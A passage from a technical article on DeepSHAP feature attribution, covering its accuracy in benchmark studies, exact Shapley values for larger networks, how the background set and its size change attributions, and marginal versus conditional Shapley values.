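|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality in US health surveys | Tree model, with attributions for its loss | Ranked by their effect on the loss, for 1,000 people | Best on negative attributions, competitive on positive ones | About 100 times faster than the other three |
| MNIST | Convolutional network feeding a tree model that recognizes zeros | Top 10% of pixels | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME | About 10 times faster |
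| Home-equity credit applications | Tree model for fraud and neural network for credit, both feeding a bank's tree model | Top 5 of 22 | Similar to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME | About 10 times faster than LIME, and several orders of magnitude faster than the other two |

In their preprint's MNIST test, Chen and colleagues explained five images at a time against 100 background images and repeated the test 20 times with new images. DeepSHAP's speed advantage depends on the settings of the competing methods, each of which used 100,000 samples. Fewer samples would have made them faster but their results noisier.

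All three comparisons include tree models, for which an exact algorithm computes the Shapley values, and the mortality test has no neural network. They therefore give more evidence about the extension than about DeepSHAP on a single network. For single networks, Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Schwab and Karlen, which found DeepSHAP fast and effective in an ablation test on networks for MNIST and CIFAR images. They also report good ablation results on random deep models, which suggests that the attributions follow a network's behaviour even when its predictions are useless.

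The ablation test uses only the ranking of the features, so attributions can score well even when they differ in size from the exact Shapley values. In the worked example with $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, DeepSHAP gives $(7/6,\,1/3)$ and the exact values are $(5/4,\,1/4)$. Both rank the first feature higher, so they would get the same score.

Exact Shapley values can score worse than an incorrect ranking on tests that remove the top-ranked features and measure the drop in output. Suppose a network computes $\max(a,b)+c$, with $a=b=5$, $c=3$ and a background of zeros. The output is 8, and the Shapley values are 2.5 for $a$, 2.5 for $b$ and 3 for $c$. Removing the top two features, $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, lowers the output to 5. A method that wrongly ranked both $a$ and $b$ above $c$ would score better, because removing those two lowers the output to 3.

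In a 2019 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues explained a recurrent network feeding a tree model, trained on simulated data with 60 features. They hid all the features and restored them one at a time, starting with those with the largest attributions. DeepSHAP scored slightly higher than IME with 4,000 samples and KernelSHAP with 2,000, although those two methods, unlike DeepSHAP, give the correct Shapley values on average. Chen and colleagues suspected that sampling noise had lowered the other two methods' scores. That is plausible, and noise is a real problem for users, but the result can't show that DeepSHAP was closer to the exact values.

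### Later layers and known effects

An explanation of a prediction should depend on the whole network, including its last layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested DeepLIFT and seven other backward-pass methods or families of methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, which are often used to produce heat maps of images. Only DeepLIFT's explanations depended on the parameters of later layers.

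DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass, so this result favours it over the other fast methods. The result rules out one serious fault, ignoring some of the network's layers, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because attributions can respond to every layer and still be far from the Shapley values.

Simulated data allow a more demanding check, because the experimenter knows how much each feature contributes. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated outcomes by adding up separate effects of the features and some random noise:

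$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,g(X_1)+\dots+\beta_p\,g(X_p)+\varepsilon$$

The function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous for numerical features, and other simulations used binary and categorical features. In one experiment with 12 features, the coefficients $\beta_j$ were 0.1 for weak effects, 0.4 for medium and 1 for strong. Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks for this experiment and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects $\beta_j\,g(x_j)$ over the test data.

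DeepSHAP's attributions correlated strongly with the true effects, and methods based on Shapley values tended to capture weak and medium effects better than other methods did. DeepSHAP with RevealCancel, a version that neither DeepExplainer nor Captum offers, did especially well on binary and categorical features. In a separate experiment, only 10 of the 20 features had any effect. Plain gradients identified those 10 almost perfectly when the effects were linear or the features categorical. Among the other methods, DeepSHAP with RevealCancel was the most reliable, and it outperformed the general-purpose SHAP method.

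In this additive setup, a feature's exact Shapley value is its effect minus its average effect over the background set. So if a network has learned the data well, attributions that correlate highly with the true effects also correlate highly with the Shapley values. The test is still nontrivial for DeepSHAP, because the hidden units of a fully connected network mix the features.

But correlation ignores scale, so attributions half the correct size would score just as well. The data also contained no correlated features and no interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Shapley values are hard to compute because of interactions, which Koenen and Wright left to future work.

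### Exact values for larger networks

DeepSHAP has been hard to test on realistic networks because exact Shapley values were available only for small problems. *Verified SHAP*, published in 2026, extends exact values to larger problems with techniques from neural network verification, a field that proves what a network can and cannot output over a whole region of inputs.

The method works with groups of subsets. A group might contain every subset that includes feature 3 and leaves out feature 7. For each group $G$, verification techniques give a guaranteed lower limit $\underline{\Delta}_G$ and upper limit $\overline{\Delta}_G$ on what feature $i$ can add to any subset in the group. These limits bound the Shapley value:

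$$\sum_G \Lambda_G\,\underline{\Delta}_G\ \le\ \phi_i\ \le\ \sum_G \Lambda_G\,\overline{\Delta}_G,\qquad \Lambda_G=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Here $\Lambda_G$ is the group's total weight in the Shapley formula, $s$ is the number of features whose presence or absence the group fixes, and $r$ is the number of those fixed as present. The algorithm repeatedly takes groups whose limits are loose and splits each by whether a further feature is present, until the bounds are tight enough or meet.

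In the worked example with the background sample $(0,0)$, the first feature adds 1 if the second is absent and 2 if it is present. If we treat both cases as one group, we can only tell that the first feature's Shapley value is between 1 and 2. Splitting them into two groups, each with weight $1/2$ and a known contribution, gives the exact value of 1.5.

The method saves time when a feature adds the same amount to every subset in a large group, because it doesn't have to split that group further. With 100 background samples, it computed exact values for a trained network with 25 features in a median of 316 seconds. The shap library's exact algorithm, which goes through every subset, ran out of GPU memory above 20 features. For a network with 60 features, the method took 13 seconds to bound every Shapley value to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output. It also computed exact values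 for an MNIST image divided into 64 blocks in 34 seconds, using a background of zeros.

It failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. The number of groups can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

*Verified SHAP* lists DeepSHAP among the existing estimators, but its main accuracy comparison covers KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR, which all rely on sampling. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, and TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. The exact Shapley values used in that comparison could also be used to measure DeepSHAP's accuracy on trained networks with around 25 features, many more than the four-input ReLU has.

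## How the choice of background changes the attributions

Changing the background set changes the average prediction, and therefore the total that DeepSHAP divides among the input features. The population that users draw background samples from determines what the attributions compare the input against, and the number of samples determines how much the attributions depend on which samples happen to be drawn.

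### Which population

A single all-black image is a common background for explaining image classifiers. Chen and colleagues compared it with a background of 1,000 random training images, using a convolutional network that classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured how much credit went to pixels of each brightness. Dark pixels received little credit with the black image, even in visibly important parts of the picture, but a large share with the training images.

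Features that match the background sample get no credit, so black pixels get none when the background is black. Their exact Shapley values would also be zero, so a more accurate algorithm wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues found the same bias with IME and integrated gradients. They judged by eye that the second set of attributions looks more sensible, since nobody knows the correct attributions for a photograph. But attributions computed with a black background clearly can't show that a network recognized a black cat by its fur.

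In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years, based on data from the US health survey NHANES I. When the background was a random sample of the whole survey population, his age and sex received much of the credit, because many people in the sample were younger or female. When the background included only older men, his sex received no credit, his age received less, and physical activity became much more important.

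Both explanations can be right. Suppose age entered the network linearly with weight $w$. The man's age would receive an attribution of $24w$ against a population with an average age of 50, and $5w$ against men with an average age of 69. The first is age's contribution to the difference between his risk and the population's average, and the second is its contribution to the difference between his risk and his peers' average. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a 67-year-old man, Chen and colleagues pointed out that doctors would be unlikely to compare such a patient with much younger people.

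Chen and colleagues proposed finding suitable comparison groups automatically with k-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups of similar cases. They formed eight clusters by age and sex, and explained each person's prediction using the people in the same cluster as the background set. They recommend clustering on meaningful characteristics that people can't change, because these then receive little credit and the attributions concentrate on the rest.

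In an ablation test on men aged 62 to 75, attributions from the clustered background did much better than those from the general population. But the test replaced removed features with the average values of older men, so it measured how well each set of attributions explained differences among older men, which only the clustered background was meant to do. The result confirms that the background should match the question, but it doesn't show that the general population is wrong for a different question.

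The same distinction matters for rare outcomes. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, applied DeepSHAP to a network that predicts deaths in hospital from 21 variables. The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in which 8.8% died. They compared a random background set, which has about the same share of deaths, with one in which half the patients had died. With the random background, they marked 14 points that broke the general trend in a plot of attributions against variable values, such as a patient whose attribution for age was unexpected at that age. All but three disappeared with the balanced background. When they also balanced the patients to be explained, the top-ranked variables were better predictors in newly trained networks.

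Survivors lower the average prediction of the unbalanced background. The attributions of patients who died should therefore have a larger sum, since they explain the difference from a population at lower risk, though Liu and colleagues suspected that this background exaggerates them. The balanced background compares patients with a mixture in which half die. This comparison may be useful for separating the two outcomes, but the mixture doesn't describe the hospital's patients.

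Sometimes the question being asked suggests which examples to use as the background. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless network traffic, so the attributions explain how a suspicious record differs from normal ones. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) includes a test that replaces a zero or mean background with real states close to the one being explained. The attributions then describe how a forecast responds to small, realistic changes.

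For text, it's less clear what a neutral input would be. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, looked for a document equivalent to the black image. They explained three networks that score how relevant a document is to a search query, using the top three documents for each of 50 difficult queries. The background sample kept the same query and changed only the document. They tried five kinds of background document, and the most important words for any two kinds usually overlapped by less than 50%.

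For the query "cult lifestyles", one document described clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. The word "cult" ranked first with all five backgrounds. With placeholder tokens as the background, the next words were "followers", "black" and "fraternities". With a low-ranked search result as the background, they were "numbers", "english" and "college". The top-ten lists for these two backgrounds had only "cult" in common.

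To judge which background was best, Fernando and colleagues calculated what share of LIME's ten most important words appeared among DeepSHAP's top 50.

| Background document | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder tokens for unknown words | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.582 |
| Very common words | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| Words unlikely to fit the query | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.643 |
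| Random document from the collection | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Document from the bottom of the top 1,000 results | 0.639 | 0.759 | 0.625 |

No background was best for all three networks. LIME only approximates the true attributions, as Fernando and colleagues acknowledged, so a high score means agreement with another approximation.

Genomics has a more settled convention. By default, tangermeme shuffles the DNA sequence being explained while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. The shuffled copies keep the sequence's general chemical composition but break up motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to. Each sequence therefore has its own background set, and the attributions show what the order of its letters adds.

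A single shuffle leaves some letters unchanged by chance, and these receive zero credit even inside a motif. If the four letters are equally common, this happens at roughly a quarter of positions. In tangermeme's tutorial, the attributions for two copies of the same motif in one sequence became more similar as the number of shuffles rose from 1 to 50, with smaller gains at the higher numbers. According to the tutorial, all-zero and uniform backgrounds are alternatives, but nobody really knows which background is best because there is no clear way to evaluate them.

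*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers Shapley values for networks that model physical systems, compares zero and mean backgrounds. They gave very different attributions for the same input, but these scored about equally on faithfulness. The paper recommends reporting the background together with the attributions.

### How many samples

SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background samples. It describes 100 as enough for a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 as enough for a very good one, and it puts the variance at roughly "1/sqrt(N)" for $N$ samples. That is actually the rate for the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. DeepSHAP's attribution for feature $i$ is an average over $N$ background samples, so if the samples are independent,

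$$\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the attribution from one background sample to the next. Ten times as many samples cut the variance tenfold and the sampling error about 3.2-fold, at ten times the cost.

More background samples can't remove the bias of the backward pass. In the worked example with $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, suppose half the population is at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$. The second feature's attribution is then $2/3$ or $0$ with equal probability, so $\sigma_2=1/3$. The standard error is 0.033 with 100 samples and 0.011 with 1,000. But the expected attribution is $1/3$ however many samples we draw, which is 0.083 above the exact Shapley value of $1/4$, so going beyond 100 samples would help little here.

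Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the sampling error on MIMIC-III. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 31,442 hospital admissions and used DeepExplainer to explain its predictions for the other 13,476. They drew 100 background sets of each size (100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 samples) and calculated how much the absolute attributions varied between sets of the same size. The table shows this variance, summed over all explained admissions, for four of the 21 variables.

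| Variable | 100 samples | 500 samples | 1,000 samples | Reduction from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 | 13.7-fold |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 | 5.1-fold |
| Platelet count | 325.33 | 49.46 | 23.21 | 14.0-fold |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 6.54 | 2.65 | 22.7-fold |

Among the 21 variables, heart rate and sodium mark the two ends of the range of reductions. The reductions are scattered around the tenfold drop that theory predicts, and all are larger than the 3.2-fold drop that the documentation's formula implies.

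Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution and compared the rankings between draws. They divided each ranking into quarters and used two measures, both of which equal 1 for identical rankings. The Jaccard index, which measures how much the variables in each quarter overlap, rose from 0.868 with 100 samples to 0.924 with 1,000. A score adapted from BLEU, a measure of translation quality, reflects how often the same variables follow each other in the same order. It rose from 0.432 to 0.644, so the exact order still varied between draws with 1,000 samples. The top and bottom quarters were more stable (BLEU scores of 0.657 and 0.818 with 1,000 samples) than the second and third (0.476 and 0.624).

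Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest background set that the user's computing resources allow, and doing a trial run with 100 samples to estimate the computation required. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one network, and other networks may need more or fewer samples. Users can check whether their background set is large enough by drawing a second one and comparing the attributions. In *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*, García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026) did something similar for networks that classify quantum states. They ran DeepExplainer repeatedly with newly drawn data and averaged the results. For a given input, averaging ten runs with 100 new samples each gives the same result as one run with all 1,000, but the separate runs also let users estimate the sampling error.

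One shortcut is to summarize the training data with a few k-means cluster centres and use those as the background. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* with Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, using 100 background samples. Cluster centres made repeated runs more consistent, but the attributions could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues explain that a compressed background defines different Shapley values, so the runs may agree on values other than those for the full data. This problem also applies to DeepSHAP, but the amount of variation they found may not, because both methods they tested sample hybrids at random and DeepSHAP doesn't.

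Some researchers use fewer than 100 background samples. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to detect depression from 19 channels of brain activity in 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They split the participants into five groups and trained five networks, each tested on a different group. For each network, they ran Captum's version of DeepSHAP with 40 random training samples as the background. By the formula above, this makes the sampling error about 1.6 times as large as with 100 samples.

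They then used each of five attribution methods to rank the channels by importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (a heat-map method) and permutation importance (which scrambles one channel at a time) agreed closely, with values from 0.87 to 0.93. DeepSHAP's agreement with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44.

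Šarčević and Frid attribute this gap to the methods' different assumptions. The background may also have contributed, since DeepSHAP compared each recording with real ones, while integrated gradients used zeros or random noise. They checked how sensitive integrated gradients was to its background but report no such check for DeepSHAP, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the background. DeepSHAP's attributions had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.185, which means that the credit was spread most evenly, although Šarčević and Frid describe these attributions as the most concentrated.

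### Correlated features

Even with a well-chosen background, the attributions depend on how the method combines it with the input. DeepSHAP approximates marginal Shapley values, although SHAP's documentation still describes DeepExplainer as approximating "conditional expectations", following the 2017 definition. The difference between marginal and conditional values matters when features are correlated.

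Suppose a network takes two features but uses only the first, so that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Both features have a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.9, and the input is $(1,1)$. When only $x_2$ is present, the marginal version replaces $x_1$ with its overall average, 0. The conditional version uses the average of $x_1$ given $x_2=1$, which is 0.9 because $x_1$ tends to be high when $x_2$ is.

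| Present features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are $(1,0)$. The conditional ones are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45$$

So $x_2$ receives almost half the credit, although changing it would never change the output. Chen and colleagues describe a real case in their 2022 survey. Conditional Shapley values gave body mass index high importance in a mortality model that didn't use it, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which influenced the prediction.

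Marginal values are better for debugging a network because they show which inputs it uses. Conditional values are more useful for finding out what information a prediction carries. For example, they can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic, such as sex, through other features that correlate with it.

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on how the network behaves on unrealistic inputs. The network $f$ above and $g(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2)/2$ give similar predictions on real data, where the two features are usually close. But their marginal values at $(1,1)$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ respectively, while their conditional values are $(0.55,0.45)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. The difference in marginal values is important if someone will change one feature without the other, and irrelevant otherwise.

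*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024), which uses DeepSHAP to explain a factory scheduling system, lists unrealistic data points among the limitations of SHAP methods. DeepSHAP runs the network only on the input and on background samples, which are normally real data. The unrealistic points come from the definition of the Shapley values it tries to approximate, which combines some features of the input with others from a background sample.

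This makes the problem harder to fix in DeepSHAP than in methods that build the hybrids explicitly. The system in *Protocol-Aware Auditing*, for instance, repairs Kernel SHAP's hybrids so they pass its checks for valid network traffic, but with DeepSHAP it can control only the background set. Choosing background samples that resemble the input may help, and Chen and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage of clustering by age and sex.

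Users who need conditional values have to use another method. Averaging over real cases that match the present features rarely works, because with many features few or no cases match. The two most promising approaches, according to the 2022 survey, are to train a generative model that fills in realistic values, or to train a second network that predicts the original network's output from any subset of the features. Both add a model whose errors are hard to measure, because the true conditional averages are known only in simple artificial examples.
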